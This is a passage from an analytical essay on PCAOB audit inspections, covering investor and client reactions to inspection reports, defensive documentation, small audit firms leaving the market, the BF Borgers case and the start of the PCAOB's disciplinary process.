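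The auditor's opinion on internal control over financial reporting is a more serious alternative explanation. It became compulsory for American companies worth more than $75 million for financial years ending from November 2004, just as the first full inspections were taking place. Foreign companies had until 2006 or 2007. Leuz and his co-authors therefore looked at smaller American companies, which were exempt and should have shown little increase if the new opinions had caused it. The response of their share prices to a 1% earnings surprise grew by 1.1 percentage points, against 0.9 points for the companies that were not exempt.

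The response grew by 0.9 points for companies without an ICFR opinion and by only 0.2 points for companies with one. This is further evidence against the opinions as the cause. But if inspection made investors trust auditors more, the response should have grown about as much for clients with an ICFR opinion as for the others. Many clients with an ICFR opinion received their first one in the same months as their auditor's first full inspection, and some of those opinions disclosed weaknesses, which may have hidden a gain.

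Companies might also have improved their reporting on their own after Enron. Andersen's former clients had the most reason to do so, and earlier research had found that they increased their disclosure more than other companies did. But investors' response to earnings news grew less at those companies than elsewhere. The comparison of small auditors also helps separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms, because these auditors' first inspections were spread over three years and rarely coincided with another reform.

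The researchers do not rule out that inspection worked only in combination with other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. They say a thoroughly reformed peer review might have restored trust equally well, and they did not count the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, but the study used only public data, so sceptics can repeat it.

### Clients after a bad report

A company choosing an auditor needs to know which firm is better, and greater trust in accounts generally does not help it choose. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) counted the clients each firm gained and lost in the twelve months after its inspection report, using the first 545 reports, published from 2005 to 2007. They left out clients whose auditor had resigned, because they wanted to know what clients thought of the firms. They did the same for 1,982 peer review reports published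 between 1997 and 2007.

| Report | Number | Firm gained clients, net | Firm lost clients, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, no weakness | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB, one weakness | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32% | 34% |
| Peer review, clean opinion, no weakness | 1,018 | 17% | 8% |
| Peer review, clean opinion with weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Peer review, modified or adverse opinion | 64 | 6% | 27% |

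Firms with several weaknesses both gained and lost clients more often, mainly because they were bigger. Inspectors review more files at bigger firms and so find more faults, and a firm with hundreds of clients rarely ends a year with the same number it started with. Lennox and Pittman adjusted for size. They also checked whether clients reacted to the most severe findings or to undisputed ones, and whether they reacted earlier, when the inspectors finished their visit. They found no significant reaction in any of these tests, but the figures were in the expected direction, so a modest reaction may have gone undetected.

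Peer review opinions, by contrast, clearly influenced clients, even though the profession ran the scheme and reviewers rarely criticised firms. Firms knew this, and 18 of the 26 that received a modified or adverse opinion had a different reviewer the next time, compared with about a third of the others.

Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to what the reports contained. A peer review gave the firm an overall verdict and published the weaknesses in its quality control, and clients reacted more to those weaknesses than to faults in individual audits. The PCAOB gives no overall verdict and at first keeps quality-control criticisms secret. Clients probably also reacted more to bad peer reviews because they were rare and made a firm stand out. Only 3% of peer reviews ended in a modified or adverse opinion, whereas 54% of the PCAOB reports listed at least one weakness.

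Other research did find a reaction among firms inspected every three years. The researcher Daugherty told Compliance Week that firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose their listed clients, and that the smallest firms lost them fastest. The clients typically moved to other small firms without a bad report. Lennox and Pittman found no such reaction when they tested small firms separately, so the question remains open.

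A client may leave a criticised auditor to avoid scrutiny rather than to find a better auditor. Erinc (2021) found that companies misreporting their accounts were more likely to dismiss an auditor whose inspection findings exposed them to the regulator's attention. For these companies, the report was a warning that an inspector or a newly careful auditor might discover the misreporting.

### Published quality-control criticisms and the Deloitte order

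If the missing quality-control criticisms explain the weak reaction, clients should respond when the PCAOB publishes a Part II criticism that a firm has failed to fix. Earlier work, including a 2014 study by Albert Nagy, found that these published criticisms gave clients new information about audit quality. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* covers 158 Part II texts published from 2004 to 2012 and reports that auditor dismissals and resignations mostly came within a year of publication.

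Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) tested this again by comparing changes in audit firms' market share before and after the criticisms were published, and concluded that clients already seemed to know about them. This is plausible, because a firm may tell its clients what the PCAOB keeps from the public. If so, a company's directors learn little from publication, but its shareholders have been relying on the auditor without knowing about the weaknesses.

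Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied how publishing Part II of an inspection report affected the fees and audit quality of the largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year. In an early version of the research, they found that publication damaged the firms' reputations. So few of these firms have had a Part II published that one or two cases can determine the result.

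Sanctions are easier to interpret than inspection reports because they accuse a named firm of a breach. In December 2007 the PCAOB issued a disciplinary order against Deloitte, which Leuz and his co-authors used to check their measure. They report that prices respond less to earnings news when audit quality is in doubt. They say the wider research, including a 2015 study of the Deloitte order by Boone, Khurana and Raman, is somewhat mixed but generally supports the view that investors and clients respond to inspection reports and sanctions.

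### Why foreign auditors gained clients

Aobdia and Shroff found that foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after PCAOB inspection. For example, an auditor with 12% of its national market would grow to about 12.6%. According to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, the study tested whether inspection makes others value an auditor's assurance more.

This is consistent with Lennox and Pittman. In the United States, every firm that audits issuers is subject to inspection, so inspections could distinguish one firm from another only through the contents of the reports. In Brazil or India, the PCAOB inspected some auditors but not their competitors, so a client could choose an auditor under American oversight without reading its inspection report.

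The contents of inspection reports may also have mattered abroad. Shroff found that companies raised more capital after their auditor received a clean report, which suggests that some lenders and investors took the contents into account.

### What audit committees say

An American company's audit committee chooses the company's auditor, sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work, so committee members have the most direct use for inspection reports. PCAOB staff spoke to more than 250 committee chairs in 2025. They spoke to 272 in 2024 and 230 in 2023, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* (2026).

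In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), 65% of the chairs said they had reviewed either the latest inspection report on their auditor or information on the PCAOB's website. The share who had read the report itself may be lower. About a third said they had looked at neither, even though people talking to a regulator have some reason to exaggerate their interest in its work.

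The chairs said they regularly considered inspection results when they assessed their auditor, though not as the decisive factor. Some used the reports as a warning sign. Many relied mainly on the audit firm's own summary of its results, given in slides or a conversation. Slides let a firm choose what to emphasise. But the firm can also tell the committee things the public report omits, and some chairs said their auditors had shared quality-control criticisms and explained how they were fixing them.

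Audit committee chairs give more weight to what they can see for themselves. Cooley's *14 Lessons Learned from the PCAOB’s Conversations with Audit Committee Chairs*, which covers the previous year's interviews, lists industry experience, technical expertise and a stable team as the top reasons for keeping or replacing an audit firm. These criteria are sensible, but a team could meet them and still test too little.

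The audit profession encourages directors not to read too much into inspection reports. An article for members of the US National Association of Corporate Directors cites a count by the Center for Audit Quality for 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found 1,451 of 4,668 audits deficient, but only 37 led to a major restatement. The article's claim that inspections confirmed the audit opinion 99% of the time goes too far, because the absence of a restatement means only that nobody found a material error.

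### Why the reports are hard to use

#### Clients are not named

The PCAOB's public inspection reports do not identify the companies whose audits were deficient, so an investor can learn little from them about any one company. Inspectors found eight deficient audits among KPMG's roughly 850 issuer clients in 2025. An investor who owns shares in one of those clients, and knows nothing else, can put the chance that its audit was one of the eight at about 1%. Even a report with many serious findings therefore gives investors little reason to sell. The company's audit committee can learn more because it can ask the auditor whether the PCAOB inspected the engagement and what it found.

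In a 2020 speech, Brown asked the PCAOB to reconsider keeping clients anonymous in its public inspection reports. He said that the law leaves the form and content of those reports mostly to the board's discretion, and that the board had decided in its early days not to name clients.

#### Reports arrive late

Lennox and Pittman found that reports came out an average of eight and a half months after an inspection ended. The wait can now be longer. In spring 2026, when many companies asked shareholders to approve an auditor for that year's accounts, the latest reports on the Big Four were from February 2025 and mostly covered audits of 2023 accounts. Some of the chairs interviewed in 2025 were frustrated by when reports came out, especially Part II.

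#### Rates are poor guides to the better firm

Many audit committee chairs told PCAOB staff that they compared deficiency rates across firms and over time, although the PCAOB warns that the audits it inspects are not a representative sample. Differences between firms can also arise by chance. In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 8 of 64 KPMG audits and 3 of 64 EY audits. If the two firms were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in nine, according to a two-proportion test.

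The ranking is also unstable. A company that left EY in 2025 because inspectors had faulted 28% of its audits, and moved to PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had a rate of 16%, would have seen EY at 5% and PricewaterhouseCoopers at 9% a year later. Raw counts of weaknesses are an even worse guide to audit quality. Larger firms generally do better audits, but in Lennox and Pittman's data, firms with at least 100 clients averaged 10.5 weaknesses per report, while firms with a single listed client averaged 0.5.

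#### Few firms can take the client

A large multinational needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, which in practice means one of the Big Four. Independence rules narrow the choice further. A company that uses one of the four for bookkeeping or other services that auditors may not provide to their audit clients must end that work before hiring the firm as its auditor. It may also want to avoid the firm that audits its closest competitor. Sometimes only one realistic alternative remains. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had far higher deficiency rates in 2025 than any of the four, so a dissatisfied client would find little reason in the inspection reports to switch to either.

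Changing auditors is also risky. Chairs praised firms with low staff turnover because the team gets to know the company, and a new firm has to start again. KPMG was auditing Issuer E for the first time when it failed to test whether the company had recorded its inventory at actual cost. A committee that reads a bad report may do better to keep its auditor, demand a more experienced team and ask for evidence that the firm has fixed the fault. Market-share studies would not detect this response, because the company has not changed auditors.

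### Plaintiffs' lawyers as readers

Shareholders can sue an auditor without comparing it with competitors or finding a replacement. Nathan Lundstrom found that publishing inspection findings exposes audit firms to more litigation, according to the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). The findings may help lawyers argue that a firm's work was habitually careless, even though the PCAOB says that a deficiency is not a ruling that the auditor broke the law.

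Firms that do worse audits would attract more lawsuits whether or not anyone published their faults, so the effect of the report is hard to isolate. If publication does add to the risk of lawsuits, a bad report can cost a firm money even when all its clients stay. The added risk also gives the firm a reason to dispute the wording of each finding, and to build audit files that will look good to an opposing lawyer as well as to an inspector.

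## Defensive auditing and the growth of documentation

A partner reviews an audit's work papers, next year's team starts from them, and an inspector or an opposing lawyer may study them later. Defensive auditing is work that an auditor does to satisfy an inspector but that adds little or nothing to the chance of finding an error. It resembles a doctor ordering a needless scan in case the patient sues.

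Documentation is not defensive in itself. Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, each test a manufacturer's $12 million provision for warranty repairs. Both compare the provision with three years of claims, recalculate it and question the engineer who chose the failure rate. Ana writes a page explaining which claims she used and why she accepted the failure rate. Ben writes "tested, reasonable". An inspector would probably fault only Ben, although he tested the provision as well as Ana did.

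Ana's page is useful because somebody else can find her mistakes. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of missing something important, such as a model recalled in December, and a partner who can follow the work catches half of such mistakes. The chance that a mistake goes uncaught is then 2.5% for Ana and 5% for Ben. If Ana adds 30 screenshots of the claims database and a memo paraphrasing the auditing standard, and the partner still catches only half of the mistakes, the additions are defensive.

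A file is also more useful if the auditor completes it promptly. The PCAOB shortened the deadline for completing files so that auditors would have less time to alter them improperly and inspections could start sooner (Federal Register, 2024).

### Auditors' accounts of inspection

For *PCAOB Inspections*, Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) collected 55 surveys and 20 interviews between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of various ranks and firms. Respondents described inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury, so the researchers analysed inspection as a trial in which the guilty go on supervised probation. Respondents thought inspection had improved audits, but they also said teams were so concerned with passing that they documented excessively and ticked boxes instead of thinking critically. Some believed this focus on procedure was making auditors worse accountants.

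Inspectors and auditors also saw risk differently. Inspectors start from the PCAOB's standards, whereas auditors start from their firm's methodology. An auditor who follows the firm's manual can therefore still be surprised by an inspection finding, and may respond by documenting more next time.

Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019), in *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced auditors. The auditors said that wanting clean inspection reports had substantially changed their audit procedures and their firms' quality control. But they had little trust in the PCAOB, and the researchers concluded that the auditors complied because they feared enforcement, not because they agreed with its view of a good audit. Auditors who comply only out of fear have little reason to do work that inspectors cannot see.

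Interviews with 20 people can show that defensive work exists, but not how common it is. According to UWM's *How Do Auditors React to Being Inspected?*, a later survey of 120 experienced auditors at global firms found that some used the inspectors' feedback to improve later audits, while others made changes that would help them pass the next inspection without improving the work. Auditors who found the inspectors knowledgeable and open-minded, or who felt supported by their firm, were more likely to learn from the feedback.

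Inspectors also report a large effect. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, 78% of 170 inspectors in 20 countries outside the United States said that auditors frequently or very frequently adjusted their procedures in response to inspections, and 69% said the same of quality control. However, inspectors have an interest in believing that their work matters, and a changed procedure may be a better test or only more documentation.

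### Hours, fees, staff and attention

Aobdia found 9% more audit hours after a critical inspection. The increase could reflect better testing, more paperwork or both. Even the extra partner time may have gone partly into writing and reviewing defensive memos.

The higher fees that DeFond and Lennox found are ambiguous in the same way, because clients would also pay for unnecessary documentation. *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees* finds that fees change differently after findings about auditing standards than after findings about accounting standards, mainly at firms inspected every year. The change in fees therefore depends on what the inspectors criticised, but it doesn't show what the extra hours produced.

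The evidence on staff turnover is weaker because it is based on perceptions rather than counts of resignations. Some of Westermann and colleagues' respondents thought that the stress of inspection, on top of tight budgets, would make it harder for firms to attract and keep talented people. In *Three from the PCAOB*, SEC Commissioner Peirce warned that a 2024 rule making it easier to punish individual auditors for negligence would make them afraid of being second-guessed. She said this fear would make them risk-averse and give them another reason to leave, but acknowledged that many factors contribute to the profession's shortage of recruits.

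Auditors can predict fairly well which parts of a file inspectors will read. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* reports that the areas with the most findings, including revenue, inventory, acquisitions and impairment (writing down assets that have lost value), have stayed largely the same over time. A team with spare hours has good reason to spend them on these areas. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation* argues that the PCAOB's frequent scrutiny of income tax audits makes auditors concentrate on tax, and that clients then learn more about tax from them. This gives reason to expect auditors to shift their attention, but it does not establish that they neglect the areas inspectors rarely open.

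The extra work that Aobdia and Petacchi found on audits that teams expected their own firm to review is better evidence of shifted effort.

### Does inspection crowd out judgment?

The case that inspection lowers audit quality has four premises:

1. Inspectors judge an audit by its file.
2. Auditors therefore work to produce a good file.
3. Auditors' time is limited, so work on the file displaces other work.
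4. The displaced work includes the thinking that finds errors, so audits get worse.

#### Inspectors judge the file

The PCAOB's 2026 procedures keep the interviews with the audit team, so auditors would have a chance to explain themselves. They still have good reason to write things down during the audit, because even a good explanation months later is weaker evidence than a note made at the time.

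The PCAOB also denies that it punishes reasonable judgments. In a statement that DeFond and Lennox quote, it says it bases findings "only on failures to obtain sufficient audit evidence". KPMG's 2025 report gives this some support, because more documentation would not have fixed the five audits in which the firm had left a point untested.

#### Auditors optimise the file

The interviews and the survey support this premise, but auditors have an interest in complaining because lighter inspection would save their firms money and critical reports damage careers. Ege, Knechel and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB’s Relationship With the Audit Profession*, studied the early years, when large firms attacked findings in their published replies to inspection reports. Firms with a more hostile tone later had more findings that led clients to restate their accounts. These firms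 may therefore have been doing worse audits, although inspectors may also have looked harder at them because of their replies.

However, auditors' admissions that they tick boxes are more believable than complaints that inspectors are unfair, because the auditors are criticising their own work. The same respondents' view that audits had improved is credible for a similar reason. Former inspectors also see room for improvement. Starling Insights' *Shortcomings in the US PCAOB's Inspection Process* (2023) describes a survey of 25 of them, from which Maksymov and Westermann drew several proposals for changing inspections.

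Producing a good file often requires a good audit. For example, an auditor can't honestly put a bank's confirmation in the file without getting it from the bank. But an auditor can write a persuasive memo about why a forecast is reasonable without testing the forecast well. Defensive auditing is therefore probably most common in the audit of estimates.

#### Time is limited

Audit teams work to budgets and deadlines, and *In the Arena*, a PCAOB board member's speech to accounting academics, describes unrealistic time budgets as a sign of a culture that harms audits. But budgets can grow. Suppose a team normally spends 5,000 hours on a client and adds 9%, or 450 hours, after a finding. If documentation takes a hypothetical 600 more hours, the team has 150 fewer for everything else. If it takes only 200 more, the team has 250 more for testing. Whether documentation leaves less time for testing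 therefore depends on how much of the added time goes into the file, which total hours don't show.

The same speech suggests that AI could speed up testing and free auditors for work that needs judgment. AI could also draft the memos. Defensive documentation would then take less time away from other audit work, but a long memo would be weaker evidence that an auditor had thought about the estimate.

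#### Judgment suffers

Westermann and colleagues' respondents reported a decline in critical thinking. Stuber and Hogan found that banks' loan-loss estimates became less accurate after criticism, as one would expect if inspection encourages defensive auditing.

*The Truth About Public Accounting, Part III*, a Going Concern column, reports that restatements arising from PCAOB inspections of the Big Four fell by 79% between 2012–2015 and 2016–2019, while restatements overall fell by 29%. This might support the worry about accounting skill, since inspectors and auditors may have become more interested in procedure than in whether the accounts were right. The fall could also partly reflect a drop in the share of audits chosen for risk, from about 95% to 75%, though the column dismisses this explanation. If only risky audits led to restatements, that change alone would cut them by 21%, or by 44%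 when combined with the general decline (1 − 0.71 × 0.79). Better audits of risky clients could explain some of the rest, and restatements after inspections are so rare that a few cases can change the percentage a lot.

Writing can also improve judgment, because a partner who has to explain why a client's sales forecast is plausible may find no good reason to believe it. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* concludes that more frequent inspection led to "more rigorous and informed auditor decisions" at small and midsize firms, the opposite of what the crowding-out argument predicts.

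Other outcome studies also count against the conclusion. Restatements fell after critical findings in the United States, auditors gave more adverse ICFR opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong, and accruals improved after inspections abroad. These results already include any harm from defensive work, so the benefits were probably larger, though there may still have been some harm. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for some estimates but not for audits as a whole.

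### How to tell waste from assurance

Researchers could sort accounting errors by how often inspectors check the area where each error occurred. The invented figures below are errors left uncorrected by the audit, per 1,000 companies, before and after inspectors increase pressure.

| | Areas often inspected | Areas rarely inspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After, if the extra work is real assurance | 45 | 40 | 85 |
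| After, if auditors only moved their attention | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| After, if the extra work is only paperwork | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Researchers who looked only at revenue would count the second and third rows as the same success. The best time to run the test is when the PCAOB changes its focus, as it did with ICFR in 2010, because other causes of error are less likely to change in the same accounts that year. The test would require several years of restatements.

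The PCAOB could reduce auditors' incentive to shift attention toward the areas they expect it to inspect by making its focus harder to predict, which Logothetis says he wants to do. His planned shift towards inspecting quality-control systems could also reduce defensive work on engagements, but firms might then produce just as much documentation to make those systems look good.

US regulators' milder attitude to inspection may provide another test. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) quotes the SEC's chief accountant as wanting to avoid "unnecessary inspection findings". If firms respond by documenting less and errors do not rise over the following years, much of the old documentation was probably unnecessary. If errors do rise, the cause will be less clear, because firms that fear inspectors less may also test less.

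A firm could measure the value of documentation by planting a realistic mistake in copies of finished files and giving reviewers either the full file or a short version without the checklists and screenshots. If reviewers of the short version caught as many mistakes, the extra pages added no assurance, at least for review. With 100 reviews of each version, the firm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%.

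## Small audit firms that left the market

Some auditors responded to inspection by adding unneeded documentation to their files, and others stopped auditing issuers altogether. Small firms are the most likely to stop, because they can give up their few listed clients and rely on other work. If the firms that stopped were mostly bad auditors, their exit raised average audit quality.

### The exits after 2002

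The main evidence comes from DeFond and Lennox's *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011). They found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 SEC clients, left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. However, clients of the four largest audit firms make up most of the market by value.

DeFond and Lennox judged the quality of the firms that left by whether they had avoided the AICPA's peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules, and by how severe their peer review and inspection reports were. On these measures, the firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed.

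The severity of the reports is the better measure, because a reviewer had looked at the firm's work. Failure to comply with PCAOB rules is weaker evidence, since a firm that had already decided to leave the market had little reason to comply. This objection applies less to firms that avoided peer review before 2002.

Clients of the firms that left the market hired new auditors, who were more likely to give them going-concern opinions. DeFond and Lennox treat this as a sign of better auditing, which it is if the old auditors had been too lenient with struggling companies. But as with the foreign auditors that Lamoreaux studied, the number of warnings doesn't show how many were deserved. A new auditor who hardly knows a company may also warn more readily than one who has audited it for years.

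DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improved audit quality by giving bad auditors a reason to leave. That reason was probably the threat of inspection more than its results, because most of the firms that left did so before they could have been inspected. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, date the exits to between 2002 and 2004, and the PCAOB began inspecting small firms only in 2004. Bad auditors may have left because they knew what inspectors would find. But registration and the other new rules arrived in the same years, and they could have driven small firms out even if the PCAOB had never planned to inspect them.

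### Bad auditors and expensive clients

A firm that does good audits may also leave because it has too few issuers to cover the fixed cost of being regulated. Suppose registration, training and a compliant quality-control system cost any firm $50,000 a year. That is $1,000 per issuer for a firm with 50 issuers and $25,000 per issuer for a firm with two. If the smaller firm charges each issuer $40,000, it has $30,000 left to carry out both audits, and it will probably give up those clients.

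How exits affect audit quality depends on which firms leave. The table starts with 100 hypothetical firms with ten clients each. Audits miss errors at 15% of the 40 weak firms' clients and 5% of the 60 sound firms' clients. Thirty firms then leave, and their clients spread evenly among the rest.

| Who leaves | Weak firms remaining | Sound firms remaining | Clients with missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
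| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 9.0% |
| 30 weak firms | 10 | 60 | 6.4% |
| 20 weak and 10 sound firms | 20 | 50 | 7.9% |
| 12 weak and 18 sound firms (a random mix) | 28 | 42 | 9.0% |
| 30 sound firms | 40 | 30 | 10.7% |

DeFond and Lennox's results point to the second or third row, because the firms that left were worse on average, though many sound firms may have left too. Cost and quality are hard to separate, since a firm with two issuers gets little practice in auditing them and may be both expensive to regulate and below average. Investors would gain from that firm's exit even if it left only to save money. The best test of the motive would compare firms that left with firms that stayed and had the same number of issuers.

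There is some evidence that cost mattered. DeFond and Lennox suggested in their later research on ICFR audits that small firms' clients refuse to pay for the extra work that follows a critical report. If so, the firms have to absorb the cost or leave the market.

Some companies left as well, ending their SEC reporting while their shares continued to trade. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributes a spike in these departures largely to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many of the companies had poor prospects or wanted to escape the cost of compliance, but in some cases controlling insiders seem to have wanted less scrutiny. When a company goes dark, its auditor loses an issuer even though no one has judged the audit, and shareholders get less information without getting a better auditor.

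### BF Borgers

A bad firm can attract more than its share of departing firms' clients, although the table is based on an even spread over the remaining firms. BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm owned by Benjamin Borgers, kept gaining public-company clients even though PCAOB inspectors had found severe deficiencies in its audits. Those clients included Trump Media & Technology Group, the owner of Truth Social.

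The SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024. Its order covered 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on the firm's audits or quarterly reviews. The SEC found that at least 75% of these filings relied on work that did not meet PCAOB standards, and that the firm's failures had affected more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied work papers from earlier engagements, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC.

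This firm fabricated its work papers, so it already knew what was wrong with them and inspection could not have taught it much. The prospect of another inspection didn't deter it either. The remaining way for inspection to raise audit quality was to help push the firm out of the market, but a critical inspection report does not by itself stop a firm from signing audit opinions. Either its clients or a regulator must act on the report.

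The evidence that clients leave audit firms after critical inspection reports is mixed, and a company that misreports its accounts may prefer a lax auditor. Some small companies probably want the cheapest audit opinion that the SEC will accept. A firm that skips most of the work can charge less than honest competitors, so poor auditing may help it grow.

Delay in closing a bad audit firm does more harm when the firm is growing. Suppose a firm starts with 100 issuers and adds 60 a year, and 75% of its audits are substandard. In three years it signs 100 + 160 + 220 = 480 opinions, of which 360 are substandard. If a regulator closes it after the first year, it signs only 75 substandard opinions. Closing it early also means that 100 companies, rather than 220, have to find a new auditor. Other small firms have to take on these clients quickly, which is also risky, as Marcum's rapid growth showed.

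A lighter sanction could limit the damage while a case proceeds. The PCAOB barred Shandong Haoxin from accepting new clients. In the example, a similar ban after the first year would hold the three-year total at 300 opinions, 225 of them substandard. This is better than 360 but much worse than closing the firm.

The BF Borgers case shows that when a prompt sanction does not follow an inspection, investors can be exposed for years to a firm the regulator already knows is bad. It is one extreme case, so it cannot establish how often inspectors identify a bad firm that then keeps operating. Inspectors can refer cases to the SEC, so their findings may have contributed to the firm's eventual closure, but by then hundreds of companies had relied on it.

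The PCAOB can also remove firms itself, though its disciplinary cases are slow. Its 2025 news releases include two revocations of registration, on June 24 and July 22, both connected with Chinese companies. It did not revoke the registration of Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, until July 21, 2026, over violations in six issuer audits. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, reports that the firm and its managing partner also received a joint $60,000 penalty, and that the firm may apply to register again after taking remedial steps. In November 2026 the PCAOB created five specialised enforcement units, including one for firms outside the global networks, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). That unit would be well placed to catch another firm like BF Borgers, if it moves quickly.

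### The 97 firms of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, the PCAOB sent 97 registered firms a "Notice of Delinquency and Impending Withdrawal", according to its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) calls this the largest mass revocation in the PCAOB's history. The firms received notices because they had stopped filing annual reports and paying annual fees, not because of bad audits. Under a rule the PCAOB (2024) adopted, it can treat a firm that does neither for two consecutive years as having asked to withdraw. The rule first applied to reports and fees due in 2025 and 2026, so these are the first firms it could affect.

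The 97 firms were probably not active auditors. When the PCAOB adopted the rule, it described 80 delinquent firms, which included sole practitioners who had died, firms that no longer existed and foreign firms that it could not reach. None of the 80 had issued an audit report for a public company between January 2021 and August 2024, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Approves New PCAOB Procedure That Revokes Delinquent Firms’ Registrations*. The 97 met a similar test of delinquency. Removing them probably changes few audits or none, but it makes the register more accurate, which is one of the rule's aims according to its Federal Register notice.

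The number of registered firms is a poor measure of exclusion for the same reason. It fell by 6% in 2025, from 1,544 to 1,444, but Accounting Today reports that 863 of the remaining firms do no audit work that requires registration. The other 581 include 112 American firms that audit only broker-dealers (securities firms that trade for customers or themselves) and 246 firms worldwide that audit one to five issuers.

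Of the firms that withdrew in 2025, 58% said they did no work that required registration, and 7% cited increased regulation. If between 100 and 150 firms withdrew, that 7% is about seven to ten firms. More may have left because of regulation. A firm that dropped its last issuer because of the rules and withdrew a year later could truthfully say it no longer did work that required registration. Others may have merged with a larger firm to share the cost of complying.

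### Liability, quality control and help for small firms

Critics argue that recent PCAOB rules push out firms that investors would want to keep. One such rule, from 2024, replaced a recklessness standard for individual auditors with a negligence standard. SEC Commissioner Peirce objected that it could be particularly hard on small and foreign firms, and noted that the PCAOB itself had said the change "could lead some firms to exit the issuer audit market". The PCAOB expected the remaining market to have "a higher concentration of more capable and compliant audit firms". Peirce replied that the PCAOB should help firms improve instead of leaving the market to the biggest ones.

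The PCAOB's position holds only if weak firms are again the most likely to leave, as DeFond and Lennox found after 2002. That should happen if the PCAOB punishes the right people, because careless partners have more to fear. But careful partners may pay more attention to a new liability rule than someone like Borgers, who invented work papers while inspectors were visiting his firm. A careful partner with only two issuer clients also loses little by dropping them.

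The actual risk of punishment looks small. The PCAOB estimated that the rule change would lead to two or three more cases a year, and three cases would affect about 0.5% of the 581 firms that do relevant audits. Even so, more firms could leave the market out of fear of the rule than are punished under it.

QC 1000, the new quality-control standard, is a clearer example of a fixed cost. The September 2026 amendments did not exempt the 246 firms with one to five issuers, which have the fewest clients to spread the cost over. In early 2025, the PCAOB did withdraw two other rules that would have made firms report more about themselves and their audits (SEC, 2025).

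The PCAOB also offers small firms help. It announced online workshops on QC 1000 for them in July 2025 and published questions and answers on the standard in August 2026. PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) lists forums in Denver, San Francisco and Richardson, Texas, between September and November 2026 on auditing small businesses and broker-dealers. Such help makes sense for firms that inspectors seldom visit, but forums will mostly attract firms that already want to comply.

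Once QC 1000 is in force, the PCAOB could use inspection results to find out which kind of firm the standard drives away. It already has results for many of the firms with one to five issuers. If the firms that give up their issuers had as few deficiencies as those that stay, investors will have lost some sound auditors. If they had clearly more, the standard will have driven out weaker auditors, as happened from 2002 to 2004.

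## Secret disciplinary proceedings and political control of the PCAOB

BF Borgers kept signing audit opinions despite bad inspection results. If a firm won't settle, the PCAOB must win a disciplinary case to remove it for bad work, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps that case secret while the board decides it. The number of cases the board brings depends partly on the SEC, which appoints the board's members and can dismiss them.

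### From inspection to sanction

The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2011) outlined the early stages of a PCAOB case for defence lawyers. A case that nobody settles goes through these steps:

1. Inspectors refer the matter to the PCAOB's enforcement staff.
2. The staff make an informal inquiry. If they need more power to demand documents and testimony, they ask the board to order a formal investigation.
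3. The staff tell the auditor which charges they plan to recommend, and the auditor can reply in writing.
4. The board opens a disciplinary proceeding. A hearing officer, who acts as the judge, makes the first decision.
5. The board reviews that decision if either side appeals.
6. The auditor can ask the SEC to review a sanction. The SEC may increase, reduce or cancel it.
7. The auditor can challenge the SEC's decision in a federal court of appeals.

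According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB finalised 51 enforcement cases in 2024 and 37 in 2025, and settled all but one of the 88.

### The Gately case

James Gately, the owner and only employee of a small accounting firm in Florida, was the first auditor to contest a PCAOB sanction before the SEC. The fullest account of his case is the SEC's 2010 opinion on the appeal, *In the Matter of the Application of Gately & Associates, LLC*.

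Inspectors began trying to arrange a visit in early 2007. They postponed it several times because Gately was having medical treatment in Miami and his files were in storage in Orlando. He later reported a stolen computer and a fire. The inspectors picked two of his audits and offered to review the files remotely, but he missed five deadlines between September and December. He said he would give up his registration, which would have ended the inspection, but then changed his mind.

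Between August 2007 and February 2008, Gately signed 14 audit reports on public companies. He signed 11 of them after the final deadline, including reports on the two clients whose files the inspectors were still waiting for.

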